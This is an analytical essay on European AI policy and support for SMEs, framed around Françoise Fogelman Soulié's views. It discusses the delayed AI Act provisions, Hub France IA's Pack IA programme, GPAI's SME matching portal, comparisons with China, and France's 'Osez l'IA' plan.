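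Fogelman Soulié co-chaired GPAI's working group on innovation and commercialisation with Laurence Liew of AI Singapore. In 2021 the group started a project, *Boosting Innovation while Regulating AI*. It tried twice to map existing regulation, but both attempts stalled for lack of expert input. The group then turned to a questionnaire on the cost of compliance.

The group's archive on the OECD's website, *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation*, contains no results from the questionnaire. The last item on the project is an overview from November 2023, which describes a move from general principles to concrete guidelines and measures of impact. GPAI was integrated with the OECD in mid-2024. The archive still lists the project as current.

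This shows how hard the information was to collect, even for an international group with access to experts in many countries, but it is weak evidence about whether regulation harms innovation. A completed questionnaire would still have answered only part of that question. Companies can report what they spend on lawyers and documentation, but a survey of existing companies misses products that the rules kept off the market and customers who bought only because the rules reassured them.

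### The AI Act in December 2026

The Act is now partly in force. In 2026 the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws. In its press release on the June vote, *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament describes the changes as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Mills (2026) gives the new dates in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

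| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as harmful social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | In force since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
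| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

Besides the postponement, the amendment simplifies the obligations of smaller organisations, as Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. It also tightens the restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child abuse.

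The postponement came mainly because the harmonised standards were late. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to deliver them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft standard to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management. That month the two bodies shortened their procedures, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. Even a finished standard gives a presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

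These standards are the nearest thing to the "norms" that Fogelman Soulié wanted to push for in 2018, so it matters who writes them. Technical experts draft them, and national committees comment and vote. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that a code of conduct requires the experts to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even against their employers' wishes. Organisations for small firms, trade unions and consumers can also take part, some with EU funding. If the standards set a permitted difference between groups for a CV tool, the people in this process will have chosen it. The worry about industry's influence on the expert group applies here too, and more is at stake because following the standard counts as following the law.

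Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case against the rules in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. He argued that Europe's many overlapping digital laws, including the AI Act, hold back its technology companies, especially smaller ones. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk part of the Act until its drawbacks were better understood. Measured against Draghi's criticisms, the Omnibus achieved little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave Brussels more time.

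G'Sell objects to the delay for the opposite reason. She told Renaissance Numérique that Europe sends "a very contradictory signal" when it adopts ambitious rules and then retreats from them. She also defends the Act as sparing companies 27 different national laws. This defence fits Fogelman Soulié's position, since in 2022 she named the fragmented European market, not regulation, as the main barrier to the use of AI.

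A good argument for some delay is that a small firm that has to comply before the standards exist must pay lawyers to guess what they will contain. But the delay also hurts the companies that her 2018 argument was meant to benefit, because a firm that prepared for August 2026 has already paid for compliance, while its competitors can sell for another 16 months without it.

The delay also disadvantages job applicants. Data-protection and discrimination law already protect them, but the Act's specific duties on data quality, logs and human oversight will not apply to CV tools before December 2027. Article 111 also largely exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, until their makers change the design significantly, so a longer delay will exempt more systems.

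## Bringing AI into smaller companies in France, Europe and China

Hub France IA dates from 2017. In 2018, Fogelman Soulié told The Innovator that the association worked mostly in Paris and mostly with large companies, helping them analyse their needs and plan their move to AI. She hoped to start an effort for SMEs that autumn and to set up local hubs in other regions later.

The Hub has grown since then. Hub France IA's *Fédérer les acteurs français de l'IA* (2023) gives more than 130 members, and its *Uniting the national AI ecosystem* (2025) gives more than 300. The Hub's English website, *Federating French AI players*, lists more than 200 member organisations but also "800 members", so the Hub evidently counts members in more than one way. Its working groups cover subjects such as health, industrial maintenance, human resources and AI security. One group helps professionals work out which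 AI Act rules apply to them. The transport and logistics group set up its own association, AI Cargo Foundation, to build a shared platform for the sector. Rim Tehraoui succeeded Antoine Couret as the Hub's president in 2024, according to ActuIA.

In February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris, Fogelman Soulié, the Hub's scientific adviser, moderated a round table on what will come after large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It was part of ELEVATE, an evening event that the Hub organised with several partners. Hub France IA's newsletter *Quelle energie a l'AI Action Summit !* (2025) records the subject but none of her views on it.

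She is not named among the drafters, reviewers or contributors of the Hub's 2026 white paper, *IA, Démocratie & Souveraineté*, although contributors could choose to stay anonymous. In it, Cronel, Epalle and colleagues object that AI development currently serves company profits and productivity without any long-term political project, and they want the debate to go beyond competitiveness. In 2018 Fogelman Soulié argued for AI in smaller companies almost entirely on grounds of competitiveness. But she also complained that Europe had no common vision of where it wanted to go, and Cronel and colleagues agree with her on that point.

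### Small projects for companies without AI skills

Fogelman Soulié told The Innovator that start-ups probably have the technology but may lack money. Large groups don't always have the expertise, but they have ways to get it. Her main worry was medium-sized companies, which she said make up most of European business. They lack AI skills, and if their competitors acquire AI and they don't, "they might not survive".

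She thought public funding did little for smaller companies. In France it went largely to research, and smaller companies would not "fill out thick application documents" to get the rest. At the European level, she feared more "enormous projects that go nowhere". She proposed instead to choose many small teams through light applications, give each a room, sandwiches and six months, and continue only with those that met their objectives. Most would fail, and the few that succeeded would get heavy funding.

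The case for this depends on how hard it is to tell from applications which ideas will work. Suppose that one idea in ten would work, that nobody can tell which in advance, and that an agency has €3 million. If it gives €1 million each to three projects, it has a 27% chance of backing at least one idea that works. If it instead gives €50,000 each to thirty teams, that chance rises to 96%, and it still has half the budget left to give €500,000 each to three of the teams that met their objectives.

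The six-month trial doesn't have to be very reliable. On average, three of the thirty ideas are good. If the trial passes all three and wrongly passes a third of the other 27, twelve teams are left. Three chosen at random from those twelve would include 0.75 good ideas on average, against 0.3 if the agency had relied on applications alone. But each winner gets half as much as under the first scheme, so the method suits a tool for sorting invoices better than a large AI model, which needs a lot of money from the start.

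Since October 2019, the Hub has run Pack IA with TeraLab, the big data platform where she once worked. The programme resembles the first half of her scheme: it pairs a company in the Paris region with an AI supplier for a three-month first project. According to Hub France IA's *L'intelligence artificielle au service des PME* (2026), a project costs €37,000 before tax and the region pays half. Business & Décision, another of her former employers, is also a partner, but there is no record of her designing the programme.

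Acorus, a building-renovation company with 1,000 employees, used Pack IA to clean up a database of more than 50,000 products and materials, and deployed the result within months. The IT director of Infopro, a business-information company, found three months too short to develop a product fit for production, though the project did clarify the next steps. The chief executive of Muzéo, which makes decorative art for buildings, said the company could not have tried AI without the programme, but could not afford everything that might follow and was looking at other sources of funding. Fogelman Soulié's plan addressed this problem by providing heavy funding after a success, whereas Pack IA subsidises only the first project.

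These cases come from a brochure of success stories, so they cannot show how often projects fail, but they give some idea of who takes part. Nine of the first eleven companies in the brochure are at an "advanced" stage of digital transformation, so they are hardly the SMEs that she says "probably have no idea what AI is". The eventual target was 100 projects a year, according to L'Eau, l'Industrie, les Nuisances' *L'association Hub France IA met l'intelligence artificielle au service des PME-ETI franciliennes*. It is unclear how many the programme has completed.

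A national funding call comes closer to her whole scheme. *CDC des Pionniers de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) provides for a simplified application and fast decisions. Projects go through three phases, with more money and tougher selection at each one, and the call accepts ideas whose success is highly uncertain. France 2030's *28 nouveaux lauréats de l'Appel à projets « Pionniers de l'IA »* announces a further round of winners. Nothing suggests that the government took the idea from her, and venture capitalists have long funded companies in stages. The call is also aimed at innovative AI projects, which a medium-sized manufacturer without AI skills is unlikely to have.

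### The fragmented market and GPAI's portal

In 2022 she put the emphasis on the fragmented European market, and told UnternehmerTUM that it caused several difficulties:

- Companies struggle to get data for European needs, such as recordings for French speech recognition.
- Start-ups struggle to raise enough money to grow.
- Skilled people find too few high-level jobs, and European companies cannot match the salaries that American technology giants pay in Europe.
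- SMEs struggle to identify partners they can trust.
- Buyers with sensitive applications struggle to find European products.

Market fragmentation explains some of these problems better than others. A start-up that has to adapt its product to many languages and national rules grows more slowly, which puts off investors. But an SME in Lyon that cannot tell a good AI supplier from a bad one would have the same trouble in a fully unified market.

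Her working group at GPAI tried to solve the supplier problem with a web portal. According to GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group SMEs Committee Report* (2025), first issued in 2021, the group's SME committee had found that smaller companies did not know whom to trust, what AI could do for them or how to plan its adoption. Ingo Hoffmann of AI.Hamburg and her co-chair, Laurence Liew, led the project. In *Broad Adoption of AI by SMEs*, Tan (2022) credits Fogelman Soulié and five other experts with significant contributions to the report on the project's field test.

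A company starts with a questionnaire called AIMIND, which scores it from 0 to 5 on organisation, ethics and governance, business value, data and infrastructure. The average determines its category and the advice it gets. DIH4AI (2024), a note on the French part of the test, reproduces the scale:

| Category | Average score | Suitable way to adopt AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Unaware | Below 2.5 | Buy ready-made solutions |
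| AI Aware | 2.5 to 3.4 | Buy ready-made solutions |
| AI Ready | 3.5 to 4.5 | Build pre-trained models into its own products or processes |
| AI Competent | Above 4.5 | Develop custom models |

A company's average score can hide its most important weakness. For example, a company that scores 4 on four of the dimensions and 1.5 on data averages 3.5 and counts as AI Ready, even if its data are too poor for its planned project.

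Suppliers fill in their own questionnaire, SPMIND, and the portal's operator interviews them. The suppliers then publish a profile and examples of their work for other companies. To find a match, an SME searches these examples and contacts a supplier directly.

France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested the portal for three months from mid-June 2022. Of the 63 suppliers that registered, 47 reached the interview and 29 had a profile. Fifty-three SMEs took the AIMIND test. In Poland, 27 SMEs took it, but only one supplier had a profile and none had uploaded an example, so there was almost nothing to match the SMEs with.

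Of the SMEs that gave feedback, about 80% found AIMIND helpful and 75% could find an example of AI use. But the search engine matched only exact words, so a search for "vehicle" missed an example about cars, and AIMIND gave no guidance on what to do after the test. In France, where the Hub ran the trial with companies from Pack IA, DIH4AI reports that SMEs struggled to find relevant examples.

None of this shows that the portal gets companies to adopt AI. Tan reports on usability, based on about two dozen responses, and does not count contracts or completed projects. The organisers also recruited through their existing networks, so they probably missed many of the companies that had never considered AI, which were the ones that most interested them. GPAI's *Innovation and Commercialization Working Group Report* (2022), with a foreword by Fogelman Soulié and Liew, describes the project as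 aimed at SMEs "unaware" of AI.

In the foreword, the two co-chairs praise GPAI for letting countries share success stories and pool resources to build common tools. But each country still had to translate, adapt and promote its own copy of the portal. Poland's digital ministry announced its version on gov.pl on 4 December 2023. AI Singapore (2024) lists the Polish and Singaporean versions as live, and those for France, Serbia and Germany as due in the first half of 2024. It is unclear whether those three ever opened. *AI4MSP* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists the Polish portal as still active in December 2025 but gives no figures for visitors or matches.

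GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI in July 2024, creating a partnership of 44 countries that keeps the GPAI name (OECD, 2024). *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, attributes GPAI's difficulties to three causes. Centres in Paris and Montreal controlled the substantive work, so other members felt little ownership. Contributions were often voluntary or in kind, so the budget was unstable and staff kept leaving. And many experts thought their role was to recommend policy, while governments wanted practical tools. The SME portal was a practical tool, so the need for each country to find its own operator and money is a likelier cause of its modest spread than confusion over GPAI's purpose.

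### The comparison with China

Fogelman Soulié had recently taught in Tianjin when she compared Chinese and European policy for The Innovator. She thought China's AI plan of July 2017 put it two years ahead of Europe. The European Commission published its own strategy only nine months later, in April 2018, but she may have been thinking of how clear the Chinese goals were.

She was impressed that the plan had no call for proposals and no billions to hand out. The government stated where it wanted to go, companies then found ways to get very large funding, and students "all of a sudden" decided to study AI. She thought Europe had good engineers and schools but no precise vision and nobody with the power to push one through. She concluded that the Commission's top-down work needed a bottom-up effort alongside it, because a European vision would fail unless everyone was aligned. This was also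 why she wanted the Hub to build links with similar groups in other countries.

Her account makes the Chinese system look more centralised than it is. The 2017 plan set national goals up to 2030, but provinces and cities wrote their own AI plans and competed for companies with subsidies and public investment funds. Local officials had good reason to join in, because visible progress on a national priority can help their careers. This explains how a plan without a budget could lead to so much funding. It also means several cities could be paying for much the same thing. Baidu and other Chinese companies had been investing heavily in AI for years before the plan, so the government does not deserve all the credit for what followed.

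China therefore also had bottom-up work, with far more public money than an association like the Hub can offer. This supports her view that Europe needed local effort as well as a strategy from Brussels. It gives less support to her hope that local effort could make up for Europe's lack of central power, because China's local governments were following a central signal.

In 2022 she gave UnternehmerTUM a set of figures on the three regions, mostly from Stanford University's AI Index:

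| Figures she gave in 2022 | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI journal publications | 19.05% | 13.67% | 31.04% |
| Share of AI patent applications | 3.89% | 16.92% | 51.69% |
| Private investment in AI | 6.42 | 52.87 | 17.21 |
| New AI start-ups in 2021 | 106 | 299 | 119 |

The interview gives the investment figures as percentages of the world total, but they are almost certainly billions of dollars, because the AI Index reported private investment in 2021 of about $52.9 billion in the United States and $17.2 billion in China. The ranking is the same either way. Fogelman Soulié also credited Europe with "first rank" in publications, but by her figures it was well behind China and ahead of only the United States.

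The figures fit her 2018 view that Europe's weakness was in turning research into business. Europe published more than the United States but attracted about an eighth as much private investment. However, it created almost as many new AI companies as China, which suggests that European founders had more trouble raising money than starting companies. She blamed the fragmented market for the trouble raising money, among other difficulties. Patent applications are a weaker measure because they don't show how many patents will be granted or used.

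The sums under discussion have since grown much larger. In January 2025 Donald Trump announced Stargate, a plan for at least $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States. At the Paris summit a month later, France announced €109 billion from private investors, and the EU announced €200 billion. These are promises over several years, so they can't be compared with a single year's investment. Cronel and colleagues nevertheless describe the gap in capital as widening.

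### French companies and French policy now

The French government's *Plan national Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"), launched in 2025, aims for 80% of small, medium-sized and mid-sized companies, the ones she worried about, to adopt AI by 2030. In it, the economy minister writes that only 13% had really made a start. To reach the target in five years, the share would have to rise by more than 13 percentage points a year, which means that about as many companies would have to start each year as had started in total before the plan.

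How hard that is depends on what counts as adoption. The minister also reports that two employees in three may already use generative AI every day, often informally. France might already be close to its goal if this use counts. But when Fogelman Soulié spoke of improving processes, she meant building AI into work such as stock control or quality checks, and most companies have a long way to go before they do that. Her remark that SMEs probably had no idea what AI was is now out of date, but there is still a gap between knowing about AI and reorganising work around it.

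Some of the available support follows the steps she wanted. According to the Préfecture du Tarn, IA Booster France 2030 trains companies, then assesses their data, then helps them choose and introduce a solution. It gives priority to companies with 10 to 2,000 employees and more than €1 million in turnover.

The state has also drawn up a catalogue of suppliers, with the Hub's support. The Direction générale des Entreprises' *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2026) lists 88 companies, including the Hub's offshoot AI Cargo Foundation and Voxist, a supplier from Pack IA. Most of their products need no in-house expertise, whereas in 2018 Fogelman Soulié wanted companies to address the skills shortage by acquiring technical skills. A company can start faster with a ready-made product, but it still needs someone who can judge whether the product works. That judgement is especially important for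 products such as one supplier's software for analysing CVs and assessing applicants, a use that the AI Act treats as high-risk.

The catalogue is meant for companies with intermediate digital maturity, so it too does not target those that GPAI's portal would class as unaware of AI. The French Sénat calls the record of European aid to SMEs "mixed".
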